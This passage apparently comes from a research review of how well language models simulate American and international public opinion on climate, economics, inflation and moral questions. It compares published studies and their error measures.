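A belief from another group didn't help overall, so the improvement came from what the belief revealed about the person, not just from a longer prompt. The improvement depended heavily on the topic. One belief about the supernatural revealed a lot about the others, but one belief about health reduced the error on the remaining health statements by only 0.04 points. For GPT-3.5, traits alone didn't reduce the overall error.

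### Doubters who stop doubting

Simulated Americans may accept the scientific consensus too readily. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the prompt explicitly makes simulated people doubt it. GPT-3.5 played ten people with different backgrounds and opinions. At each of 100 steps, one simulated person wrote a tweet about a claim, and another read it and reacted. A second model scored each reaction from −2 (strongly disagrees with the claim) to +2 (strongly agrees).

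The claims covered five topics each from science, history and common sense. Each topic had a true claim, such as that global warming is real, and a false one, such as that it is a government conspiracy. The ten people usually started with opinions spread evenly over the scale, so their average opinion started at 0. On the science topics, the average ended at −1.70 for the false claims and 0.60 for the true ones.

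The two versions make it possible to separate a lean towards the truth from a general tendency to disagree. Call the lean towards the truth $t$ and the general lean $g$, and suppose they simply add up. The final average is then $g+t$ for a true claim and $g-t$ for a false one, so

$$t=\frac{0.60-(-1.70)}{2}=1.15,\qquad g=\frac{0.60+(-1.70)}{2}=-0.55.$$

The simulated people moved towards the truth, but they also tended to disagree with whatever claim they were discussing. To check whether the scoring model was too negative, Chuang and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings and found no such bias.

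They also ran conversations about global warming in which all ten simulated participants started out as doubters. When all ten strongly believed that warming was a conspiracy, the average fell from +2 to −1.3. When all ten strongly rejected the claim that warming is real, the average rose only from −2 to −1.2. So the doubters abandoned the conspiracy theory, but most didn't endorse the science.

The opinions also tended to drift towards the truth when the simulated people had no contact with each other and the researchers repeatedly asked each one for an opinion. The drift therefore seems to come largely from the model itself.

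Stronger instructions reduced the lean towards the truth. In one condition, the prompt told each simulated person to believe only information that supported their beliefs and to dismiss everything else. On the science topics, the final averages were then −0.78 for false claims and −0.34 for true ones. By the calculation above, the lean towards the truth fell from 1.15 to 0.22, while the general tendency to disagree stayed at about −0.55. This produced more lasting disagreement, but the disagreement wasn't necessarily realistic. Real doubters don't all dismiss every piece of contrary evidence, and the study has no human conversations to compare with the simulated ones.

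GPT-4 and Vicuna, an open model, showed similar trends. All three models were post-trained, and Chuang and colleagues suspect that training models to refute false information contributes to the drift. They did not test a base model, which might keep expressing a mistaken belief for longer.

More recent work suggests that the strength of such built-in leanings varies between models. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fitted mathematical models of opinion change to conversations between language models. Adding a term for each model's own bias on a topic improved the predictions more than adding any other mechanism. Llama 3.1's opinions depended almost entirely on this bias, while Qwen3's responded most to what the others said.

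### Errors item by item

*How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed results. The researchers gave six models the profiles of 978 Americans, including their age, race, income, party and ideology. These people had answered 20 climate questions in December 2024, and each model answered every question once per profile.

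Three of the questions have a settled answer, and the table compares people's average answers with those of three models. The highest number stands for the consensus answer.

| Question | People | GPT-4o | Phi-4 14B | Llama 3 8B | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is global warming happening? | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 3.00 | 3 |
| What causes it? | 5.01 | 5.17 | 5.18 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Do most scientists think it is happening? | 3.06 | 3.55 | 3.88 | 3.95 | 4 |

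A model's position between people's average answer and the consensus answer is a rough measure of whom it agrees with. At 0 percent it matches the public average, and at 100 percent it gives the consensus answer for everybody. Llama 3 was at 95 to 100 percent on all three questions (whether warming is happening, what causes it and what scientists think), so almost all of its agreement with the public came from agreeing with scientists. All its simulated respondents, including the very conservative ones, accepted that warming is happening. On the same three questions, GPT-4o was at 32, 16 and 52 percent respectively, and Phi-4 was at 68, 17 and 87 percent.

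On the cause of warming, the averages overstate how well GPT-4o and Phi-4 match public opinion. Both models came close to the public's average but gave the most popular answer too rarely. The median answer was 5 for each model and 6 for humans. Similarly, the model in the server example had a perfect mean but the wrong distribution.

Not every model leaned towards the consensus. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the six, scored below the public's average on all three questions. GPT-5, the newest, averaged 4.37 on the cause of warming, so its simulated Americans were more skeptical than real ones. Its other averages are less reliable because it sometimes answered 6 on questions with only three or four options.

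The remaining questions show that knowing the science can't explain all the errors. GPT-4o overestimated support for all eight climate policies and priorities in the survey, by an average of about 11 percent of the scale's length, compared with an average error of about 9 percent on the three factual questions. No scientific finding settles how much priority a government should give to clean energy, yet GPT-4o overestimated support for prioritizing it by 18 percent of the scale. It overestimated support for regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant by only 4 percent. A model's error on one policy therefore doesn't reliably predict its error on another, even within the same debate.

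Some answers were unrealistic in other ways. When asked how often respondents hear about global warming in the media, GPT-4o gave the highest possible answer for every respondent. The survey also asked when warming will start to harm people in the United States. Five of the six models never chose "right now", although the mean and standard deviation of the human answers imply that more than a quarter of respondents did. On this question, the models underestimated how urgent the public considers the problem.

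### Which groups the models miss

Kim and colleagues conclude that models compress the diversity of American climate opinion, making skeptical groups seem more concerned and concerned groups less so. The models' answers did vary 28 percent less than people's on average, but they showed a wider divide between the political extremes. On answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, very conservative respondents scored 0.18 lower than moderates with otherwise similar traits, while the difference in the models' answers was 0.25. The gap between very liberal and very conservative respondents was 0.29 for people and 0.35 for the models.

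The models' answers varied too little within groups, which could explain both results. After differences between questions and models were removed, respondents' traits accounted for 38 percent of the remaining variation in the models' answers and 23 percent in people's. The models' answers linked climate views more closely to politics than people's answers did, but reproduced only about half of the difference between women and men.

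The results for Black Americans depend on the study and on the prompt. Lee and colleagues found that the models underestimated Black Americans' belief in global warming, even with GPT-4 and the added attitudes. Kim and colleagues found a slight overestimate relative to White Americans when the prompt described the full profile, but an underestimate when it mentioned only race. With full profiles, the models also predicted more concern among Black women than Black men, but in the survey the men were slightly more concerned.

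These newer findings are tentative. The sample included only 105 Black respondents, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made. The study's most striking errors concern very conservative Black men and women. The sample would include about ten such people if very conservative people were as common among Black respondents as in the whole sample.

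## Agreement with public opinion on economics

A model that repeats scientists' views can still match much of the public on climate change. Repeating economists' views works less well on economics, because economists and the public often give opposite answers. It also doesn't help with questions that have no expert answer, such as how much a household expects prices to rise.

Economics items come in at least four kinds, and a model needs different knowledge for each.

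Policy items are about what a policy does or whether it is a good idea, for example whether tariffs protect jobs or rent control makes housing affordable. To predict the public's answer, a model has to know what people believe the policy does and who they think pays for it. Knowledge of the policy's real effects can even mislead the model.

Fairness items, such as whether the rich pay enough tax, are close to moral items. Predicting the answers mainly requires information about people's values and how these follow party lines.

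Perception and expectation items are about how much people think prices have risen or will rise. The answers change from month to month, so a model needs recent information and knowledge of how people misjudge price changes.

Answers to questions about the respondent's own finances, such as whether the household can make ends meet, depend on personal circumstances. Income statistics may be enough to estimate how a country as a whole answers, but they don't reveal much about a particular respondent.

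### Where economists and the public disagree

*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared economists' answers to policy questions with those of a representative sample of Americans. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average. The gap was widest where economists agreed most with each other. Differences in ideology and personal characteristics explained only part of the gap, and telling people what the experts thought hardly changed their answers.

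On carbon policy, for example, non-economists understood that cutting emissions costs money but preferred to pay through higher car prices rather than higher gasoline prices. Economists generally assume that the revenue from a carbon tax will return to consumers. According to Sumo's (2013) summary of the results, the public doubted that the government would spend it wisely. A model could reproduce the textbook case for a carbon tax without reflecting this doubt.

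Part of the 35-point gap may come from the wording. The online appendix of Sapienza and Zingales shows that economists and the public read different versions of the statements. On school vouchers, the economists' version described students who could take the money spent on their education to any school they chose. The public's shorter version mentioned only that education money would go to vouchers.

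About a decade later, researchers writing for the Economics Observatory, a website that explains economic research, used the same wording for both groups. They showed 100 Americans ten statements that Chicago Booth's panel of 41 leading American economists had already rated. The table gives five of the ten and the average of all ten. The shares leave out people who were uncertain or had no opinion. The last two columns, calculated from these shares, give the total variation distance between the public's answers and two predictions. The first prediction is from a model that always gives the economists' majority answer, and the second is a guess that the public is evenly split.

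| Statement | Economists who agree | Public who agree | Gap in points | Error of the economists' majority answer | Error of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies should not be allowed to charge excessive prices during market shocks | 7% | 80% | 73 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Dominant companies' market power is a significant cause of inflation | 12% | 66% | 54 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| A windfall tax on oil companies would protect households efficiently | 54% | 77% | 23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
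| A ban on junk food advertising would reduce child obesity | 83% | 61% | 22 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Securing semiconductor supplies should be a key policy goal | 100% | 95% | 5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average of all ten | 58% | 68% | 25 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

A model that always gave the economists' majority answer would be about twice as far from the public as an even split would be. A model that exactly reproduced the economists' response distribution would differ from the public by 0.25 on average, slightly more than the even split. Economists favored free markets more than the public did on the two statements with the largest gaps, but they were also more convinced that an advertising ban would work, so a simple correction for a pro-market lean would not turn their answers into the public's.

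Fewer than half of the public's responses contained an opinion, so each public share comes from about 40 to 54 people and could easily be off by 10 points. An error that size can't explain the gaps of 54 and 73 points, but it makes the small gaps uncertain.

### Agreement with economists

Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, tested how well models reproduce the judgments of economists on the Chicago Booth panels. They used 885 statements from 2011 to early 2026, with 45,983 responses from 179 experts. Fifteen models, prompted to answer as an expert academic economist, rated each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table shows how often some of the models gave the experts' most common answer, how often they came within one step of it, and how their ratings correlated with the experts' average.

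| Model | Same answer | Within one step | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 65% | 95% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 96% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 94% | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 97% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 92% | 0.51 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45% | 78% | 0.66 |

Most models got the direction right. Counting answers within one step of the most common answer makes this look easier than it is, because a model that answers "agree" gets credit whenever the most common answer is "uncertain", "agree" or "strongly agree". It is fairer to compare the models with individual economists. The economists gave the most common answer 52 percent of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did so more often.

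The models were less accurate where experts disagreed. Their error was about 0.43 points larger for each extra point in the standard deviation of the experts' ratings, and about 0.08 points larger for each extra 10 percentage points of experts who chose "uncertain". Disagreement also explained most of the models' lower accuracy on recent statements. But these factors together accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in the models' errors.

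Some of this decline also comes from how Gürdal and Torul score the answers. A model that disagrees with a statement counts as wrong even if 35 percent of experts also disagree and only 40 percent agree.

Models disagreed with each other much less than economists did. On average, two models gave the same answer to 69 percent of the statements, compared with 39 percent for two economists. For the one-third of statements that most divided economists, the figures were 61 and 31 percent. The models also hardly ever chose "strongly agree", which made up 13 percent of the economists' responses. The models' answers therefore varied less than the economists', even across models from different companies, and models' answers to moral questions show the same narrowing.

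Some of the models' accuracy may come from memorized training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose by 0.21 points on statements published after its training data ended, while Claude 3 Haiku's error didn't change detectably.

These results all measure agreement with economists, so a high score is not evidence that a model can predict public opinion. For example, a model that opposes a law against excessive prices agrees with 93 percent of the economists who took a side, but only 20 percent of the members of the public who did. The same model might still predict public opinion fairly well if asked to estimate it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the 59 Pew questions about inequality.

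### What people think inflation is

Inflation surveys offer the most detailed evidence on how models reproduce households' economic views. A central problem is that a recent model's training data may already show how inflation developed. *Inflation attitudes of large language models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2026) avoided this by using a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021, before inflation surged in Britain.

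The Bank of England researchers gave the model the traits of real respondents to the bank's February 2023 survey. The prompt also included recent price rises: 17 percent for food, 9.8 percent in restaurants and cafes, about 88 percent for energy and 5 percent for other goods. The model then chose an answer on how much prices had risen over the past year or would rise in future. The table shows the average answers in percent.

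| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Past 12 months | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| One year ahead | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Two years ahead | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Five years ahead | 3.9 | 5.4 |

The match for inflation over the past 12 months is less impressive because the prompt contained most of the answer. When the prompt left out the four price rises, the model's average was 2.7 percent. Simply weighting those price rises by each item's share of household spending gives about 9.9 percent, and the official inflation rate of 9.2 percent was closer to the public's average than the model's average was.

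The match also depended on the temperature, which Anesti and colleagues set to 1.5 because this had worked best on an earlier survey. At a temperature of 0, the average was 10.8 percent. Raising the temperature brought the average closer to the public's partly because some simulated respondents answered that prices had fallen, even though inflation was the worst in decades.

The model could barely predict individuals' answers. The correlation between the simulated and real answers on past inflation was −0.01 at the high temperature and 0.03 at the low one. Personal traits explained 11 percent of the variation in people's answers, so a simple statistical model using those traits could have reached a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.11}\approx 0.33$.

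Age was a large part of the problem. People aged 55 to 64 put inflation 5 points higher than people aged 16 to 24 with otherwise similar traits, but GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 0, put it 0.4 points lower for the older group. On housing, the model was closer to official statistics than to people's perceptions. It put inflation 1.3 points lower for people with a mortgage than for tenants in council housing. Official estimates of the inflation these groups experienced differ by 1.5 points, while the groups' own perceptions differed by only 0.1 points. The model's answers seem to reflect how inflation affects each group rather than what the group believes.

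GPT-3.5 did share one bias with the public, which was giving too much weight to food prices. Food and restaurants make up 17 percent of the price index. For each extra point of inflation in this category, the model's answer rose by 0.68 points, while the public's average perception rose by about 0.3 points in a comparison over time. The model's bias was therefore roughly twice as strong as the public's.

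Newer models would not have solved these problems. When the prompt contained no price information, the average answer was about 3 points higher for each additional year in OpenAI's release dates, even among models with the same official training cutoff. Anesti and colleagues suspect that the later models learned about the inflation surge through further training on human feedback.

### Do simulated households keep their opinions?

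*Representative Agents in Disguise* (Rillo, 2025) tested whether simulated households differ from each other as real ones do. Rillo gave Llama 3 8B the traits of 200 respondents to the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations and asked each persona for a forecast in each of 13 consecutive months. Most prompts also included a local news article. The average forecasts correlated fairly well with those of real Americans (0.76 for inflation and 0.47 for house prices).

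The personas, however, had almost no stable opinions. Among real people, some always expect high inflation and others always expect low inflation, and these lasting differences explained 47 percent of the variation in forecasts. The month explained only 2 percent. Among the personas, lasting differences explained 6 percent and the month 37 percent. With 13 forecasts from each of 200 personas, chance alone would make lasting differences appear to explain about 5 percent.

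The links between traits and expectations were also much too weak, as the table shows for inflation forecasts. Each number is a difference in percentage points between people with otherwise similar traits.

| | People | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| College degree, compared with no college | −3.63 | 0.00 |
| Income of $100,000 or more, compared with under $50,000 | −2.47 | −0.23 |
| Men, compared with women | −2.07 | −0.20 |

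Rillo found similar results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so model size isn't the only reason. *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compares models with respondents to this survey, and reports that the models' answers varied too little and reacted weakly to economic trends.

### How new information changes expectations

The most favorable result is about how people change their expectations when they learn something new. *LLM Survey Framework* (Wu, Xi and Xie, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with American households in ten waves between 2018 and 2023. Participants forecast inflation, learned the recent inflation rate, the Federal Reserve's target or its forecast, and then forecast inflation again. A control group received no information. Wu and colleagues gave the model 200 personas and told it to ignore everything that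 happened after each wave's date.

The measure of interest is how much the information reduces the influence of a person's first forecast. If the second forecast rises by $\beta$ for each extra point in the first forecast in the control group, and by $\beta+\gamma$ in an informed group, the effect is

$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

A value of 0 means the information did not change this influence, and −1 means people abandoned their first forecast completely. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.8 and the informed group's figure is 0.2, the effect is −0.75.

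In the original experiment, information had a strong effect while inflation was low and a much weaker one once it was high, presumably because people were already paying attention. GPT-4.1's personas showed the same pattern. The table shows how strongly the effects correlate with the inflation rate, for the model and for people, and how strongly the model's effects correlate with people's.

| Information | Model and inflation | People and inflation | Model and people |
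|---|---|---|---|
| Recent inflation | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Federal Reserve's target | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Federal Reserve's forecast | 0.85 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| All three | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The last column is the more direct test, and it shows only a moderate match. Wu and colleagues attribute the negative correlation mainly to noise in the human data. This isn't obvious, since each human wave typically had 15,000 to 20,000 respondents. But the Federal Reserve's forecast appeared in only six waves, too few for a reliable correlation. The model reproduced the general rule that information matters less when inflation is high, but whether it can predict the effect in a particular wave is much less certain.

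This success is compatible with the poor results for individuals. The effect is the difference between groups with and without the information, so an error that is the same in both cancels out. For example, a model can make every persona equally over-optimistic and still get the effect right.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4.1 ignored later events, since its training data run to June 2024, after the last wave. In a check by Wu and colleagues, nearly all personas denied knowing of events that hadn't happened yet. Rillo gave a small Qwen3 model a similar instruction. Asked to answer as of June 2010, it correctly denied that Donald Trump had been elected president, but its reasoning mentioned that he was elected in 2016. Knowledge that a model leaves out of its answer could still affect its forecast.

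Rillo also told a larger Qwen3 model to ignore everything after June 2019 and list economic risks for the coming year. Terms related to the pandemic appeared in 95.6 percent of the responses, counting the model's reasoning. This number is too high, because the terms included "supply chain", which economists used long before 2020. Only 11.6 percent mentioned COVID-19 or a pandemic outright, and 0.4 percent did so in the final answer.

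### Saving for retirement

If a few traits are too little to predict what someone expects, a longer description might help. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about retirement and money, using respondents in France, Germany and Spain from a survey of people over 50. It compared two kinds of persona for each respondent. One contained seven traits, such as age, income and education. The second added the person's answers to about 175 other survey questions. The model was Qwen 3 14B, because the survey's privacy rules prohibit sending the data to a commercial service.

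The table gives the total variation distance from people's answers. The last column is for a random forest, a conventional statistical method that the researchers trained on real answers to each question.

| Question | Seven traits | 175 answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are you to work full time after 63? | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Which period matters most when you plan saving and spending? | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
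| How much financial risk are you willing to take? | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Can your household make ends meet? | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| How much will €2,000 grow to in two years at 10 percent interest? | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The longer description helped on all five questions and also improved predictions for individuals. On the question about working after 63, the correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.08 to 0.28. The random forest reached 0.44 on this question, even though its response distribution was the worst of the three. The best method therefore depends on whether a researcher wants to predict individuals or the whole population.

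These gains partly reflect how much related information the prompt contained, as with the added climate attitudes in the previous section. Garzón and colleagues removed only the question being predicted from the persona, so when the question was whether the household could make ends meet, the persona could still include answers about its income and debts.

Garzón and colleagues also used American personas to try to reproduce an earlier study of why people save for retirement. Both kinds of persona reproduced the finding that people save more if they tolerate financial risk, think further ahead or know more about retirement planning. Only the longer descriptions reproduced the finding that these factors reinforce or weaken each other, but some effects had the wrong size or direction.

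### Correct answers and human errors

The question about interest tests knowledge rather than opinion. The personas with seven traits almost always gave the correct answer, €2,420, but their distance of 0.58 from people's answers implies that only about 42 percent of the respondents did. Personas with longer descriptions made more errors, but still fewer than people made.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024 to see when models make the same mistakes as people. Six of the questions are about preferences, such as how people feel about risk. In one, you have received $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the certain $500. In a second version, you have received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain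 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people now gamble, although both versions offer the same final amounts: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

The other ten questions are about beliefs, for example how to judge a probability from new evidence, and have a correct answer.

On preferences, larger and more advanced models were more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. On beliefs, larger and more advanced models were more often correct and therefore less like people. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

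Two financial tasks showed the same division. When models forecast a series of numbers, the smaller ones overestimated how long a change would last, as people do, while the larger ones were close to the truth. When models decided how much to invest in a stock from a chart of its price, the larger ones were influenced more by the visually striking parts of the chart, as people are.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes larger models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. They didn't test this explanation. The questions are famous, so a larger model may have learned the published results in training. The comparison is with the answer most people gave, so it doesn't show whether a model would reproduce the share who answered differently.

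Prompting a model to think like a rational investor made its answers somewhat more rational on both kinds of question. To follow the opposite instruction, and make mistakes as often as people do, a model would need information about how common each mistake is. With that information, it could simply output how many people would get each question right.

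## Morality, science and economics compared in the same studies

Results from separate studies of morality, science and economics can't be ranked against each other, because the studies use different models, samples and scales.

A fair comparison requires asking the same models about each subject and scoring all the answers in the same way. Few researchers have done this, and only one study covers morality, science and economics together.

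### Three subjects in one survey

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) used questions from 12 parts of the World Values Survey, including ethical values, economic values, and science and technology. Ten models, among them GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answered as if they were people from each of ten countries. Each model received six prompts, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

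For each question, Pothugunta and Lalor calculated a weighted average of people's answers and another of the models' answers. They gave more weight to respondents whose answers were closer to those of the rest of the group. The score is the share of questions on which the two averages round to the same whole number.

| Subject | Five ethnically diverse countries | Five more homogeneous countries | Average |
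|---|---|---|---|
| Economic values | 28.0% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| Ethical values | 33.7% | 49.5% | 41.6% |
| Science and technology | 36.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |
| Religious values | 100% | 80.0% | 90.0% |

Economics scores lowest of the three subjects in both groups of countries, as the hypothesis predicts, and ethics and science are about equal. But the comparison rests on very few questions. According to *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), the World Values Survey has 23 items on ethical values but only six each on economic values and on science and technology. The scores in the table are consistent with only five questions each for economics and science. With five questions in each of five countries, a score of 28 percent is 7 matches out of 25.

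Across all ten countries, economics has 15 matches out of 50 and science has 21 out of 50. The difference is 12 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 10 points even if the 50 results in each field were independent. They aren't, because the same five questions recur in every country. Replacing one or two economics questions could change the order.

The score also exaggerates small differences. Two averages that are $d$ points apart, with $d$ below 1, round to the same whole number in about $1-d$ of cases. If the models missed every average by the same amount, a score of 42 percent would mean a miss of 0.58 points and a score of 30 percent a miss of 0.70 points. That difference of 0.12 points is small on the ten-point scales that the survey uses for these three subjects. The high score for religion is harder to interpret because some of the survey's questions on religion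 are yes-or-no questions, which makes an exact match much easier.

The science questions ask about attitudes. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) lists several, including whether science makes life healthier and easier and whether the world is better off because of it. None of the listed questions has a settled scientific answer that a model could repeat. The ethical questions range from fare dodging and theft to abortion, divorce and the death penalty, so they include acts that nearly everyone condemns as well as acts that people deeply disagree about.

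Pooled results for the ten models obscure the differences between them. Qwen2.5-VL 72B was close to the human pattern on both economic and ethical values, while Llama 3 70B was among the furthest from that pattern on both. Pothugunta and Lalor also measured how much of the variation in a group's answers a single shared pattern explains. This share was 8 to 20 percentage points higher for the models than for people on economics and science, but 10 to 22 points lower on ethics. The models therefore largely agreed with each other about economics and science, even where their average differed from people's, but agreed less than people do about which acts are justifiable.

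### Ten subjects in SocioBench

SocioBench, a benchmark by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), has far more questions per subject. It draws on the International Social Survey Programme, also the source of the family-values items for 32 countries discussed earlier. Each of its ten subjects has 46 to 60 questions and 500 respondents. Each model received a description of every respondent based on more than 40 traits, and its score is the share of its answers that exactly match the respondent's.

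Of the ten subjects, family and religion are closest to morality, environment to science, and work and social inequality to economics. Random guessing is right more often on some subjects than on others because the number of answer options varies. The table therefore shows GPT-4o's accuracy minus the random-guess rate, in percentage points, and the average of this difference over all 14 models.

| Subject | GPT-4o's accuracy minus random guessing | Average difference, 14 models |
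|---|---|---|
| Religion | 40.76 − 20.84 = 19.92 | 17.5 |
| Family | 39.14 − 21.58 = 17.56 | 12.5 |
| Social inequality | 36.62 − 20.25 = 16.37 | 13.1 |
| Work | 38.94 − 22.99 = 15.95 | 13.4 |
| Environment | 37.07 − 23.22 = 13.85 | 10.9 |

GPT-4o's raw accuracy was slightly higher on the environment than on inequality, but its advantage over guessing was 2.5 points smaller. All 14 models had a larger advantage over guessing on both work and inequality than on the environment. This contradicts the part of the hypothesis that puts science ahead of economics, if attitudes to the environment count as science. GPT-4o's advantage on health, 14.09 points, was also smaller than on either economic subject.

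The results for morality are mixed. Of the five subjects, every model did best on religion, but only six of the 14 did better on family than on work. Mistral 7B beat guessing by 6.6 points on family and 12.5 on work. Whether the moral subject is easier can therefore depend on the model, even with the same questions and respondents.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues note that people's answers cluster on a few options, so always choosing the most popular answer would do better than guessing, especially on subjects where people largely agree. The descriptions also included religious affiliation, which largely predicts people's answers to many questions about religion.

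A stricter baseline can remove the models' advantage. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models with a simple lookup based on respondents' demographic traits. On the General Social Survey, the lookup predicted 58.9 percent of answers correctly, and no model did better. On items from the World Values Survey, models that had to give a single answer were 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the lookup. Applying this baseline to each SocioBench subject could change the ranking.

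### Beliefs from a debating website

Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, used a different source of opinions, the website Debate.org, where users voted for one side in debates on propositions such as "Euthanasia should be legal". The researchers had nine open models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, predict whether each of 5,775 users agreed with a proposition. They gave the models the user's personal traits, earlier stances, both or neither, and left out earlier stances that were nearly identical to the proposition.

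The score is macro F1. For each of the two answers, "agree" and "disagree", F1 combines the share of the model's predictions that are right ($P$) with the share of the users who gave that answer whom the model identified ($R$):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro F1 averages the two values, so a model can't score high by always predicting the more common answer. Random guessing gives about 50 percent.

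The models averaged 50.5 percent across all subjects, close to chance, when they had no information about the user. They averaged 57.8 percent when given the user's traits and earlier stances, and the best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached 63.5 percent. The table shows the results for four subjects. Debate.org has no category for ethics, so philosophy is the nearest match, although it presumably includes many debates that aren't about ethics.

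| Subject | No information | Traits and earlier stances | Gain in points | Majority vote of the nine models | Propositions to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 50.0% | 65.7% | 15.7 | 72.1% | 4,540 |
| Philosophy | 50.7% | 59.4% | 8.7 | 61.7% | 2,047 |
| Science | 54.5% | 59.4% | 4.9 | 64.1% | 1,771 |
| Economics | 49.0% | 58.2% | 9.2 | 60.5% | 646 |

Economics is last again, but only 1.2 points behind science and philosophy. Malone and colleagues also report plain accuracy with its margin of error, and on that measure economics and science also differ by 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 2 points. The accuracy gap is 3.4 points in the majority vote, where each model has one vote and the most common prediction counts, but this is still less than twice its standard error.

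The order is different for gains from information about the user, which improved predictions on economics nearly twice as much as on science. The models did better on science mainly because they were already above chance when they knew nothing about the user. Science might therefore be easier for predicting the majority view, and economics for telling individuals apart.

The users of a debating website are not representative of the public, and they voted between 2007 and 2018. Malone and colleagues also did not ask people to make the same predictions, so nobody knows how far 58 percent is from the best possible score.

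### Abortion in the United States and capitalism in China

*Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer a direct comparison of a moral and an economic question. The researchers used persona prompting to predict how 2,457 Americans answered whether the law should permit abortion, and how 2,000 Chinese respondents answered whether a rich person deserves better medical services. They classify the second question as one about capitalism.

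The abortion question has three answer options and the capitalism question has four, so random guessing is right 33 percent of the time on abortion and 25 percent on capitalism. The table gives each model's accuracy and, in brackets, its advantage over guessing in percentage points. For some models, the overall accuracy is calculated from the results Qi and colleagues report for separate groups.

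| Model | Abortion, United States | Capitalism, China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% (20) | 36% (11) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% (13) | 32% (7) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41% (7) | 54% (29) |
| GPT-4o | 38% (5) | 30% (5) |

Two models did better on abortion than on capitalism, one did much better on capitalism, and GPT-4o was about equally poor at both. Qwen gave the same answer for 99.89 percent of Chinese respondents with low incomes, and that answer happened to be popular, so its high score isn't evidence that it understands Chinese respondents.

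Even a consistent result would be hard to interpret, because the subject of the questions changes along with the country. The personas also differ, since the American ones included party, ideology, race and religion, while the Chinese ones included only gender, age, education and income. Party and ideology can strongly predict someone's view on abortion, but the models used them unevenly. GPT-4o correctly predicted the views of 60 percent of Republicans and 22 percent of Democrats, while DeepSeek-V3 did so for 40 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats.

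The capitalism question is arguably a moral one too, because it is about what rich people deserve and requires no view on how markets work. The comparison may therefore be between two moral questions in two countries.

### How much the choice of questions matters

An early comparison of topics shows how much the form of a question can affect the result. Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, had GPT-3.5 predict two answers from an American survey of 2011. One was whether protecting the environment or economic growth should come first, and the other was which party the respondent would vote for. They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa,

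$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of predictions that are right and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect match.

When the prompt contained only demographic traits, kappa was 0 for the environmental question and 0.145 for the vote. Adding five facts about the respondent's attitude to the environment raised kappa for the environmental question to 0.270, and adding political ideology raised it for the vote to 0.306. With these additions, however, accuracy was slightly higher for the environmental question, at 66.8 percent compared with 65.9 percent for the vote.

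These results are for questions with two answer options. When the vote question had four options, kappa fell from 0.306 to 0.109, so the number of options made a much larger difference than the topic. The study is now mainly of historical interest. It also can't rank science against economics, because its environmental question asks people to choose between the environment and the economy.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) examined differences between individual questions more closely. They put 31 items from the World Values Survey to Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B, with and without a persona based on eight traits of a real American respondent. Random guessing matched 27.3 percent of the respondents' answers. Llama matched 37.0 percent without personas and 36.6 percent with them, while Qwen matched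 39.1 percent without and 39.8 percent with. Personas made no statistically significant difference for either model.

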